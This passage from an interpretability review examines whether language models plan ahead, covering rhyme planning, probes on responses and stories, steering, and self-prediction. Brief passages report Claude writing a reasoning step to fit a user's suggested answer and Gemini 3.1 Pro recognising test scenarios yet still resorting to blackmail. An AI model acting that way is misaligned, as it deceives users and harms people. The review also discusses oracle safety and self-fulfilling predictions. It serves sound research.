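| Gemma-3 | 1B, 4B, 12B | Probes, patching | Yes | No, 0–1% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | Steering, one rhyme feature | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6B | Transcoder features, patching | No rhyme features found | No, 0.9% (0.3% without a swap) |
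| Qwen3 | 32B | Probes, patching, steering | Yes | No, 1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B–14B | Probes, patching | Not up to 8B | No, 2–7% |
| Llama-3 | 70B | Probes, patching, steering | Yes | No, 2% |
| Llama-3 | 1B–8B | Probes, patching | No | No, 0–2% |

Model size explains fairly well whether the rhyme can be read at the newline, but not whether the model uses it there. Gemma 2 9B relies on the newline, but the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Size may still matter within a family, since Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the four Gemma-3 models, is the only one that relies on the newline. Size may also explain the results in Jacopin's small models, which all had far fewer than 27B parameters.

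The model family looks more important, because both open models that use the newline are Gemma models. The tokenizer is unlikely to be the reason. Gemma's tokenizer separates a comma from the newline that follows it, while those of Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine the two in one token, but the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same tokenizer as the larger one and don't use the newline. Steering at the newline was also weak in Qwen3 and Llama-3 in Maar and colleagues' work, even though the first line in their published examples ends without a comma. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma's design or its training.

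The choice of method can't explain much of the pattern, since different methods give the same result wherever researchers have applied them to the same model. Patching and steering both show an effect at the newline in Gemma-3-27B, and neither shows one in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Transcoder steering and patching also show none in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison with Claude is less certain because the published evidence for it comes only from transcoder features.

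The simplest explanation of how the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models rhyme is that they look back at the first line. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen3 retrieves the rhyme sound late in the line. But these results rule out only a plan at the newline. A model could retrieve the sound halfway through the line and still prepare its last few words, as Qwen3 14B occasionally seems to do with phrases such as "in the night".

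Gemma-3-27B prepares its rhyme before it starts the line. It may prepare mostly a sound rather than a particular word, since the five heads copy information from the last word and Ma and Rui measured only which rhyme the line ended on. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the same model between "night" and "light", which share a sound, the effect was weaker than when they steered it between rhymes. Researchers have found particular candidate words at the newline only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

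## How much of a whole answer or story is settled before it is written?

A planned rhyme is one word, but a response also has properties that belong to no single token, such as its length, the number of steps in its reasoning or the kinds of events in its plot. A model could determine these early without having chosen any words, much as a person can decide to answer briefly before knowing what to say. In ordinary prose, a probe on one hidden state can predict only a few tokens ahead, but it might be able to predict coarse properties of the whole response from much further back.

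Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested whether a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it has written anything, can be used to predict properties of its whole response. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. Each model answered prompts from existing datasets, always choosing its top-ranked token. The researchers labelled the finished responses and trained small probes to predict the labels from those hidden states.

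| Property | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer a general question | Rank correlation 0.80–0.85 (chat), 0.41–0.64 (base) |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Rank correlation 0.67–0.82 (chat), 0.63–0.84 (base) |
| Which of four animals appears | Add a sentence with a new animal to a story | Better than chance (25%) |
| Which of five options the model picks | Explain briefly, then answer | Better than chance (20%) |
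| Whether the answer is correct | Analyse a hard question, then answer | Better than chance (50%) |
| Whether the model judges a statement correctly | Discuss the statement, then take a position | Better than chance (50%) |

A rank correlation of 1 means the probe ordered the responses perfectly, and 0 means its order was no better than random. The probes worked on new data, but less accurately. When Dong and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on another, the correlation for length fell to between 0.47 and 0.64 in the chat models and between 0.23 and 0.35 in the base models.

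If a model answers a yes-or-no question in the language of the prompt, a probe that detects French can predict "oui" over "yes" without detecting a plan. To avoid this kind of shortcut, the researchers had the models explain before answering and discarded stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

They also tested ten chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on length and choice of animal. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models, but size did not predict the results across families.

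The probes' accuracy on the animal and on the correctness of the answer was high at the start of the response, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that a model first outlines its response, then attends to local detail, then returns to the outline as the text makes it clearer. But the dip could also come from how the probes were trained. Their training data included states from the end of the prompt and from a few tokens before the key word, so it may have contained few states from the middle of the response.

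### Does the prompt give the answer away?

Hard maths problems take more steps than easy ones, so a probe that detects difficulty from the model's representation of the question could predict the number of steps even if none of the response had been planned. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with chance, not with a predictor given only the prompt text, so their scores can't show whether the probes detected a plan or just the difficulty of the problem.

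A probe can predict a feature of an answer that the model did not plan, and correctness is the clearest example. One model, asked which condition results from damage to the median nerve, chose "winging of scapula" instead of "ape thumb". It presumably did not plan to be wrong, so a probe that predicts the error has more likely detected that the question is difficult for the model.

Predicting length has a similar problem. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used probes to predict how long a model would reason. The probes did well on two tasks that require working through a list, where a longer list means longer reasoning. They did badly on a task about whether two points in a graph are connected. The length of the reasoning in that task depends on the path between the points, which the model has to find first.

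Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the information about the animal has any effect. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story, asked for one more sentence with a new animal, and trained probes on the state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, close to Dong and colleagues' original result with the same model. They scored about 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

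The researchers then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the state at the last token, at every layer, with the state from the other prompt. This forces the model to start with the same token as in the other response, and the model can use the swapped state when generating every later token. Even so, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. The swap had a larger effect on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen3 models.

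So a probe can predict the animal from a state that mostly doesn't determine it, much as a probe can read a rhyme at a line break that the model then doesn't use. But the swap doesn't show that the animal was still undecided, because it left the rest of the prompt in place. The model could have selected an animal at an earlier position or inferred it again from the story's first sentence.

Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal are rarely specific to it. In one story about a father and daughter polishing a car, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written "small" before choosing a fox. Even if it did choose the fox early, the sentence shows no sign of backward planning.

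### Why is the horizon short in grammar and long in path-finding?

A probe, which is a network trained to predict the later tokens, can learn associations of its own. *Internal Planning in Language Models* therefore uses mutual information instead, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Hidden states contain too many numbers for a direct estimate. So the researchers trained a network to compress all the states computed over a prompt, except those of the last layer, into one code from a fixed list. A second network did the same for the final-layer state at each later position, which determines the token that comes next. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated

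$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose the prompt's code and the later code can each take only two values, both equally common. If the first code always determines the second, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is zero. The measured values depend on how the compression works, so the researchers compare them only within one experiment.

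In the small models they trained, this information faded quickly in text from an artificial grammar but stayed high in path-finding. The grammar's rules mostly connect nearby tokens and allow many continuations, so a distant token depends largely on choices the model hasn't made yet.

The path-finding task is similar to Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph puzzle, but the start and goal are always the same and each graph has two correct paths. With 1 as the start and 2 as the goal, for example, the model might answer either "1 11 8 2" or "1 17 13 2". On the short paths, the states over the prompt contained more information about the node just before the goal than about the node just after the start. The researchers compare this to working backward from the goal, as a person might.

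The objection to the probes also applies here. The prompt allows only two correct answers, so the states over the prompt and the states along the path could share information because both depend on the same graph. The researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

A further comparison answers part of this objection. Each graph also contained a decoy path that doesn't solve the task. In the cases a model solved correctly, the researchers compared this decoy with the correct path the model had *not* written. In models with ordinary next-token training, the states over the prompt held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long. Both paths are in the prompt, so the difference should be smaller if the states only recorded the prompt. The models seem to have begun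 separating correct paths from incorrect ones before writing anything, though less thoroughly on the long paths, where they answered correctly only 60% of the time.

### How early does a reasoning model know its answer?

Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the answer is already settled, the steps may have little effect on it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, once wrote a step to fit the answer a user had suggested.

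Xu and colleagues looked for early answers in 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on these tasks, by reinforcement learning, to reason as decisively as possible. Their probe passes a hidden state through a small trained network and then through the model's own scoring step.

In one task, the models must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a long sequence, and they count through the sequence in writing. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, no better than a guess. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the other model. The last digit was already in the prompt, so the models could have added it to the count one step early, but apparently they did not.

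The models also did little better than guessing when they had to answer without writing out the count. This adds to the evidence from the probe's failure, because they are very unlikely to have stored an answer they couldn't compute.

For questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Yet in almost every task, these early predictions were correct less often than the model's answers when it had to respond immediately, and much less often than its answers after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan worked out in advance.

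This helps to interpret Dong and colleagues' result on multiple-choice answers, which came partly from the same set of common-sense questions. A model can often answer such a question without writing an explanation, so it is unsurprising that a probe can detect which option the model leans toward by the end of the prompt.

The early signal is still useful. When the probe was confident after five tokens, the researchers stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning and had it answer directly. This cut the reasoning short for 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the general-knowledge questions, but never for the counting task. Accuracy across all the tasks fell by about 0.03 percentage points.

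Xu and colleagues also probed for the words of the reasoning itself. Even in the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The exceptions were tasks with very regular reasoning, such as counting, where the pattern of the text makes later tokens easy to predict.

### What will happen next in a story?

A story has no correct answer, and its later events depend on many earlier choices. In an October 2026 study, Jung and colleagues tested how many events ahead they could predict a story from a model's hidden state. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Every story began from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so differences between prompts can't explain the probes' results.

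Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 important events in the stories and labelled each as a change within a character, in a relationship between characters, or in the world around them. An event could have more than one label. In a check on 30 stories, most of the human judges accepted 92% of the marked events.

At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events. The researchers scored these predictions by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to a label's frequency for an uninformative one. For the next event, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.75, while a baseline that used only how common each label was scored 0.43 to 0.47. The probes beat this baseline for at least four events ahead in every model.

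But a reader could also guess where a story is going. After a quarrel, for instance, a change in a relationship is likely. For comparison, Jung and colleagues therefore trained predictors on the text so far, which a separate model had converted into vectors. Predictors trained on the hidden states scored 0.04 to 0.09 higher for the next event but had no reliable advantage for any later event.

The probe's advantage in predicting the next event is modest, and a better text predictor might remove it. Still, the prediction reaches considerably far ahead, since events were on average about 340 characters, or several dozen words, apart. This doesn't conflict with the token-level results, because the probe predicts only the kind of event, not the words that describe it.

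### Can steering change the plot?

Jung and colleagues then used the probe's direction for relationship events to steer OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They added the direction at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model wrote, for 100 stories per condition.

| Steering strength | Toward relationship events | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17 points | −24 points |
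| 32 | +26 points | −33 points |

The figures give the change in the average share of events that involved a relationship. Steering in a random direction at the same strength lowered this share, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increases. Steering toward relationships also changed how often the other kinds of event occurred. At the higher strength, some of the resulting stories were repetitive or incoherent, and 7 of the 100 contained no events.

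The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though the probes worked best on that model. Steering in either direction made relationship events rarer and often ruined the text. The researchers ran the main experiment only on OLMo, after a pilot had shown that steering worked there. The random seeds for the 100 stories include the 30 used in the pilot.

The OLMo result shows that the direction can influence what happens in a story, but not that the state at the end of one event determines the next. The researchers steered at every token, so the steering may have made each sentence more likely to be about relationships without the model planning any event in advance.

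### Do plans grow firmer as a model writes?

All of these studies test how far ahead a model plans, but that distance may change over the course of a response. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that it does, because a prompt written by a person differs slightly from the text a model would produce, which leaves the model uncertain about what kind of response fits. On their account, the model starts with a plan based on its general expectations, then revises it as its own output makes the context more familiar. If so, early states would be poor guides to later text even if the model plans well.

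To test this, they asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random people in the UK, one after another. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses, with each list starting from a different number. The researchers then used linear regression to predict later guesses from the hidden states.

Across whole lists, the predictions became much worse with distance. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or three guesses, they improved as the lists grew. Late in the lists, the hidden states accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's later guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models increasingly stick to a plan.

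A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The models always chose their most probable token, which often leads to loops, and a probe can predict the next guesses in a repeating list from the previous ones. The prompt asked for guesses about different people, but that doesn't make the guesses independent. Predicting each guess from the earlier guesses alone would have tested this explanation, but the study didn't include that comparison. Each regression also had only 69 lists to learn from and several thousand numbers per hidden state, and the researchers describe no test on new lists.

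The other experiment looked for errors at the start of the output. The models continued a series of 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve, then a series of numbers they had generated themselves. If unfamiliar text causes the early errors, the models should start more accurately when they continue their own numbers.

Llama's results partly fit the theory. When the true average was 10, its first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. But when the true average was 30 or −30, its first number was further from that average after its own samples than after the real ones. For Qwen, the difference between the two conditions was never statistically significant. So the evidence for this part of the theory is weak. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't tested ordinary prose.

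### What sets the horizon, and which findings are causal?

Hidden states can be used to predict distant parts of a response mainly when the text so far has already narrowed those parts down. Examples are a graph with two correct paths and a common-sense question that the model could answer immediately. When each step needs the result of the previous one, as in counting, the answer can be read from the hidden states only once the steps are done. In open-ended writing, how far ahead a probe can predict depends on how much detail it has to predict. It can predict exact words a few tokens ahead, and the general direction of a story perhaps one event ahead.

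Almost all of this evidence comes from reading hidden states. Two experiments changed them instead, with different results. Hanna and Ameisen swapped a single early state, and the animal in the story usually stayed the same. Jung and colleagues changed the events by steering, but they steered throughout the story. Neither experiment shows that a property of the whole response is set at the start and then determines what the model writes. A more decisive test would be to swap the hidden state only at the end of one event, between two stories about to develop differently, and see whether the next event changes with it.

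## Is a model that plans ahead predicting itself?

A feature for "rabbit" was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the feature helped produce the line. The claim that Claude predicted its own output could mean several things.

The "rabbit" feature could be a forecast of how a text that starts this way continues, whoever is writing it, or a forecast of what this particular model will write. It could also be a commitment, meaning a state that causes the model to write the word. Or it could be part of a self-model, in which the model represents itself as a particular system and "rabbit" as a word that this system will write. One feature can fit several of these descriptions, but each needs its own evidence.

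| Reading of the "rabbit" feature | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Forecast of the text | The feature follows the habits of whoever seems to be writing |
| Forecast of the model's own output | Where the model's habits differ from other writers', the feature follows the model's |
| Commitment | Changing the feature changes the word and the words leading up to it |
| Part of a self-model | One representation of the model affects its predictions about its own output in unrelated tasks |

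The experiments on Claude support the commitment reading, at least in this causal sense, because suppressing "rabbit" changed both the ending of the line and the phrase before it. But the experiments don't separate the two kinds of forecast, since nobody compared what Claude would write with what other poets would. The Future Lens results have the same problem, because Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J's next token matched the human author's.

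### How a forecast becomes self-fulfilling

In pretraining, a model predicts words that an author, usually a person, has already written. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, calls this "postdiction". A "rabbit" feature at the newline lowers the loss if poets whose first line mentions a carrot and ends in "grab it" tend to end the next line with "rabbit". If the poet wrote something else, the prediction was wrong and training adjusts the weights, but the prediction doesn't affect what the poet wrote.

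When the model generates text, the same weights do the same computation, but the next word comes from the model. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" feature made a comparison such as "like a" more likely. Once Claude had written "like a starving", those words were part of its input, and "rabbit" became by far the most likely ending. The model's prediction therefore influenced the words that later made "rabbit" more likely, whereas in training the words after the newline would have been a poet's, whatever the model expected.

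The model doesn't have to distinguish its own words from a poet's for this to happen. At the newline it often can't, because the hidden state there depends only on the text so far. That state is the same whether the program then samples words from the model or pastes in the rest of a human poem. Only what happens next determines whether the feature predicts the poet's words or predicts the model's own output and helps cause it.

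The small transformers that Wu and colleagues trained on random numbers support part of this argument. They learned to store values for use at later positions. Their training data contained no language or authors, so preparing for later positions can't require a concept of oneself. But the stored values described past inputs, so the example isn't evidence about choosing a later output.

*Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* (Shai, 2024) clarifies what a forecast of text might consist of. A process that produces data can be in one of several hidden states, and an ideal predictor tracks how probable each state is. Shai found these probabilities in the residual stream of transformers trained only to predict the next token, and they carried information about the entire future of the sequence. A model reading a couplet could likewise track what kind of poem it is and what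 kind of poet is writing it, which would be enough to make "rabbit" likely.

The argument so far is about how the feature arose, which doesn't settle what it does now. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects on similar grounds to calling AI merely a next-token predictor. It argues that people are also predictors, of their next sensations, at the level where that description of AI is true. This would be a good reply to the claim that training on prediction prevents a model from representing itself. But the claim here is only that a model can plan a rhyme without representing itself.

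### Pretraining doesn't reward steering the text

If a model's forecasts influence the text it writes, the model might learn to write text that is easy to forecast. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this risk for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its predictions could score higher by giving answers that make the world more predictable.

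Ordinary pretraining offers no such gain. janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls it "consequence-blind" because the training text doesn't depend on what the model predicts. Looking ahead can still help a model predict the next move in a chess game, for example by working out how the opponent would reply. But training doesn't reward the model for predicting a move because that move would lead to a simpler game.

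In a reply to janus, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates this with a model that sees an input and then predicts two items in turn. Suppose the second item is always 0 when the first is 0, but is hard to predict when the first is 1. The model could make its second prediction easier by predicting 0 more often for the first item. It won't learn to do this, because training gives it the true first item before it predicts the second.

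Another of Oesterheld's examples uses the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The model has to give the 10th number, 55, and then the 11th, 89. Suppose the part of the model that makes the second prediction is too small to compute 89 from scratch. The part that makes the first prediction could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the 9th number, 34, in the decimals, so that the second part only has to add 55 and 34. Training doesn't reward this either, because the second part receives the true "55" instead of the first part's answer, and the extra decimals make that answer less accurate. The model can still pass information forward in its hidden states (pre-caching), but it gains nothing by altering the text.

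This depends on the training text staying independent of the model's predictions. Byrnes describes a system that learns to predict share prices while people secretly watch its predictions. When it predicts a rise, they buy, and the price rises. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of falls are therefore wrong more often than its predictions of rises, and it gradually stops predicting falls. The system has learned to make self-fulfilling prophecies without any representation of itself or of the people watching.

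### When the later tokens are the model's own

Most models that people use have had further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This is called on-policy training when the responses come from the model being trained. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, points out that both kinds of training make particular tokens more likely, but for different reasons. Pretraining raises the probability of a token because it came next in an existing text. Reinforcement learning raises it because it was part of a response that earned a high reward. In standard notation, the two update directions are

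$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{corpus}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[R(x)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $R(x)$ is the reward for the whole text $x$. In the second expression the texts come from the model itself, $p_\theta$, and every token shares in the reward for how the text turned out.

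Suppose human poets start a second line with opening A half the time and opening B the other half. The model completes the rhyme 80% of the time after A but only 20% after B. Pretraining pushes the model toward using each opening half the time, as the poets do. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a rhyme gives A an average reward of 0.8 and B 0.2, so the model comes to prefer A. It then chooses words partly for what it can do with them later, so it is no longer consequence-blind.

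On-policy training also changes what the hidden states prepare for. The gradient still flows back through attention from later positions to earlier ones, but the model now writes the later tokens. Training strengthens early states that helped the model reach a successful ending, even if a human writer would have ended differently. So after enough of this training, "rabbit" could be a forecast of the model's own output in a fuller sense, because it would be shaped by what the model tends to write.

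A system can predict its own later choices without a self-model. McGoldrick compares pretraining to a system that learns from grandmasters' games, and reinforcement learning to an idealised engine that has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win. Many real chess engines search several moves ahead, working out their own later moves as well as the opponent's. These engines predict themselves at every step, but the only thing they represent about themselves is which side they are playing.

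Reinforcement learning doesn't always favour planning, either. A model penalised for writing "a" and then "accountant" can avoid the penalty by planning the noun or by switching to "bookkeeper" after the article. The planning that researchers have found in open models doesn't depend on this kind of training. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhymes of base models, which have had only pretraining, and the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing "an" than the versions with further training. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained as an assistant, so both pretraining and this later training could have contributed to its "rabbit" feature.

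### Is a planned word an intention?

Philosophers of action have studied a similar distinction in people. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe contrasts "I am going to be sick", which is usually a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which usually expresses an intention. Both are about the speaker's future, but the prediction is based on evidence, such as nausea, while the intention is based on reasons for going.

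Anscombe also imagines a man who shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If his list has butter on it instead, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in the record.

In pretraining, the model's predictions are like the detective's record, because training changes them to match the text. Reinforcement learning is closer to the shopping list, because when a response fails, training changes what the model will write next time. The comparison is imperfect because the reward depends on the finished text, not on whether that text matches an earlier plan.

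Forecasts and intentions should also differ within a single line. Suppose a researcher forces the model to write a few words that lead away from "rabbit". If "rabbit" is a forecast, the model should drop it as the evidence against it grows, whereas if it is an intention, the model should try to choose words that lead back to it. The hidden state at the newline is fixed once computed, so any revision has to happen at later positions, which can give the stored word less weight. Claude has shown some of the persistence expected of an intention. With "rabbit" suppressed, it almost always finished "like a starving" with the other stored candidate, "habit", although the result made little sense. But the intervention was strong and may have given the stored words more influence than they normally have.

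J. David Velleman argues in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that an intention is a belief about what one is going to do. The belief tends to make itself true because people want to understand what they are doing. For example, someone who suddenly forgets why they are walking up Fifth Avenue will stop until they remember. On this view, people have unusual freedom in what to believe, since they can expect to go left or to go right and be correct either way.

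The newline state in Claude has something like this structure, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates and predicting either could have made the prediction true. But Velleman's beliefs are about what *I* will do, and there is no evidence that the feature contains anything corresponding to "I". Nor was the choice settled, as it would be for someone who had made up their mind, since most of the lines Claude wrote without intervention ended with some other word. However, people can intend to do something without believing that they will. In Donald Davidson's example, a man presses hard on a form, intending to make ten carbon copies but doubting that the tenth will be legible.

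### The case that models come to predict themselves

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a participant in the MATS research programme, applies an idea like Velleman's to AI. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it:

$$P(w\mid \text{the predictor believes } w) > P(w)$$

"I grab that glass of water" is an action by this definition, because believing it leads to grabbing the glass. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions, and "I will freeze" is not one because it is improbable. Believing "I will be hydrated" also helps make it true, so the post separates actions from their consequences by counting as actions only the smallest set of beliefs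 through which all the others affect the world.

If an active "rabbit" feature counts as a belief that "rabbit" is coming, that belief seems to satisfy the inequality, because Claude wrote "rabbit" far less often without the feature. But the definition is meant for a predictor that also has beliefs about its own beliefs, and so knows that expecting a word makes it more likely. The planning experiments don't test for that knowledge.

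The post expects such knowledge to come from training after pretraining. An assistant has to work out what users want, including what they expect of the assistant, and the post argues that it must model itself to model those expectations. The main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested in artificial scenarios that invited unethical behaviour. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial, and when it believed it was being evaluated, it still behaved badly about 25% of the time. In one case, its reasoning described the scenario as an AI safety sandbox in which the AI has material for blackmail, and added, "This perfectly fits the scenario."

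This is good evidence that the model's view of its situation affects what it does. It is weaker evidence of self-prediction, because a model that only predicts how such stories go would also have its character resort to blackmail. The post similarly explains the case as a model looking for the most coherent continuation.

A reply to the post points out that a model can't indefinitely keep predicting what a user thinks it will do, then what the user thinks it thinks, and so on, because each level takes computation. The reply suggests that the lowest level would use little computation to approximate what each party would do, so we should expect some inconsistency in a system's picture of itself. The post's author agrees that much is still unknown, including whether a model identifies with a character, its weights or the larger system it runs in.

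### Learning from text by earlier models

Another LessWrong post, *implications of predicting the next token*, argues that pretraining itself can produce self-modelling. The internet now contains a lot of text written by language models, and a new model trained on it has to predict what another language model would write. Models trained in similar ways tend to represent things similarly, so the new model could make these predictions with little computation by using its own tendencies as a guide. This shortcut would be more useful the more such text the training data contains.

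But the post adds that in pretraining a model never sees its own output. It learns from the text of earlier models, so any picture it forms of itself is "a phantom of the previous generation". The prompt can also change this picture. The post compares a language model to a player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street views. A prompt that describes the model can persuade it just as a "Welcome to Poland" sign persuades a player who is lost in the woods. On-policy training nearly closes the gap between the model and its picture of itself, because the model trains on text generated by its current weights or by weights only a few updates old.

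One reply is that a model could predict the text by reusing its own planning, without representing the earlier model's planning. This seems right, and it weakens the case for a self-model. If both models would end a line with "rabbit", the new one can predict the old one's text by planning the line as it normally would. Recognising that a language model wrote the text also helps, because the new model can then expect phrases the old one often uses, but models learn to recognise many other kinds of author too.

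Chopra (2026) tried to test the idea in *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*. GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, wrote the beginnings of articles from 12 recent headlines, and the base version of Qwen3-4B continued them. Qwen's continuations overlapped more with GPT-2's own continuations, which Qwen hadn't seen, than with the same stretch of articles Qwen had written from the headlines alone.

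The comparison favours that result because Qwen and GPT-2 were continuing the same opening, whereas Qwen's own articles had different openings. Two human writers continuing the same paragraph would also share more words. Chopra also added "Year: 20" to the end of each article and had Qwen complete the date. Qwen gave earlier years for GPT-2's articles than for its own, even after Chopra removed articles that mentioned a year. So Qwen may recognise something dated about GPT-2's writing, but that would be knowledge of another model.

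### Predictors kept ignorant of themselves

If planning depended on a self-model, a developer could prevent it by withholding from the system any facts about itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed something similar for safety. The oracle would learn to predict data about the world, but its world-model would have nothing specially marked as itself, its parts or its effects. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it could learn from the news that such a project existed without concluding that the project was "me". Users would ask it for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer, and then try that cure. Byrnes argued that a system that didn't know it existed couldn't try to manipulate people or preserve itself.

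Commenters doubted that anyone could build it. One argued that a system often predicts the world better if it accounts for its own effects on the world, and that nobody knows how to stop a powerful learner from learning about those effects. Another had helped to remove personal details from advertising data. The data then met the legal standard, but the company later found that it could still be used to narrow any customer down to about three people. Facts about a model may be just as hard to remove, since its output could identify it. janus reports that larger models often detect that they are generating text, because generated text drifts from what people write. When a commenter asked for examples, another said they had seen the same thing but couldn't share the outputs.

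About two weeks later, Byrnes dropped the requirement of self-unawareness. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* suggests that withholding self-knowledge from a system might make its world-model worse, since it is useful for the system to know how it came to believe something. By 2021 Byrnes thought that "self-awareness" had been the wrong term, and that the important question was whether a system does anything because of the effects its computation will have on the outside world. A system could predict its own internal activity without trying to change it.

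Withholding facts about the system would not remove the kind of forward planning found in language models. If a developer deleted every mention of AI, and every text by a model, from the training data, the choice between "a" and "an" would still depend on the next word, so representing "accountant" early would still lower the loss. Poems in the data would still rhyme, so preparing a rhyme early would also help. Myopic training discourages preparation more directly, by cutting the gradient from later positions to earlier ones. janus reports informal experiments in which this made little difference to models with 117 million parameters but hurt performance more as models grew to 1.5 billion.

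Forward planning wouldn't give a self-unaware system a self-model either. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, like those in Claude, represent a word but aren't known to mark it as the model's own. A system with them could therefore still meet Byrnes's definition of self-unawareness.

Another safeguard is to hide the system's predictions from the world instead of withholding facts from the system. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) discusses a "counterfactual" oracle, which learns only from occasions when nobody sees its prediction, so its training can't reward predictions for making themselves true. But a language model's forecasts affect its text through its own later computation, even if nobody sees them, so this safeguard wouldn't stop it from planning.

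### Separating the model's output from the corpus

To tell a forecast of the text from a forecast of the model's own output, researchers need a case where the two differ. They could easily create one by having the program that picks the tokens reject the word "rabbit". The model's state at the newline in the carrot couplet would not change, because the text and the weights would be the same. The "rabbit" feature would therefore still be active even though the model could no longer write the word. It would be a wrong forecast of this model's output, though it might still be an accurate forecast of what poets write.

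Researchers would next train the model by reinforcement learning with the ban in place, rewarding couplets that rhyme and make sense. Lines that lead toward "rabbit" would tend to fail. The model should also keep training to predict human couplets, some of which end in "rabbit", so that it doesn't forget the rhyme. Researchers would then give it the same first lines with a note that either a human poet or the model is writing, and compare the features at the newline.

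| "Rabbit" feature when a poet is writing | "Rabbit" feature when the model is writing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | The feature is still a forecast of human text, and the model avoids the word later |
| Weak | Weak | Training changed what the model expects of couplets in general |
| Active | Weak | The model has a separate expectation for its own output |

In the last case, suppressing whatever feature replaced "rabbit" would show whether the new expectation also helps cause the ending.

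That result would still have a simpler explanation than a self-model. The model might have learned how "the model" writes the same way it learned how Dickens writes, as the habits of one more author. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model to avoid "rabbit" and another to avoid "habit", then give both copies the same labelled samples of couplets by each. If each copy still predicted its own couplets better than the other copy did, it would have to be using something besides the samples. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison of this kind with models' reports about their own behaviour.

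Even this kind of advantage could come from a model running its usual planning, as the reply about reusing it suggests. Evidence of a self-model would have to extend beyond rhyme. Researchers could look for the representation that separates "the model is writing" from "a poet is writing", change it, and test whether the model's predictions about its articles, answer length and choice of plot all shift toward those for another writer.

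## Can a model tell what it was about to say?

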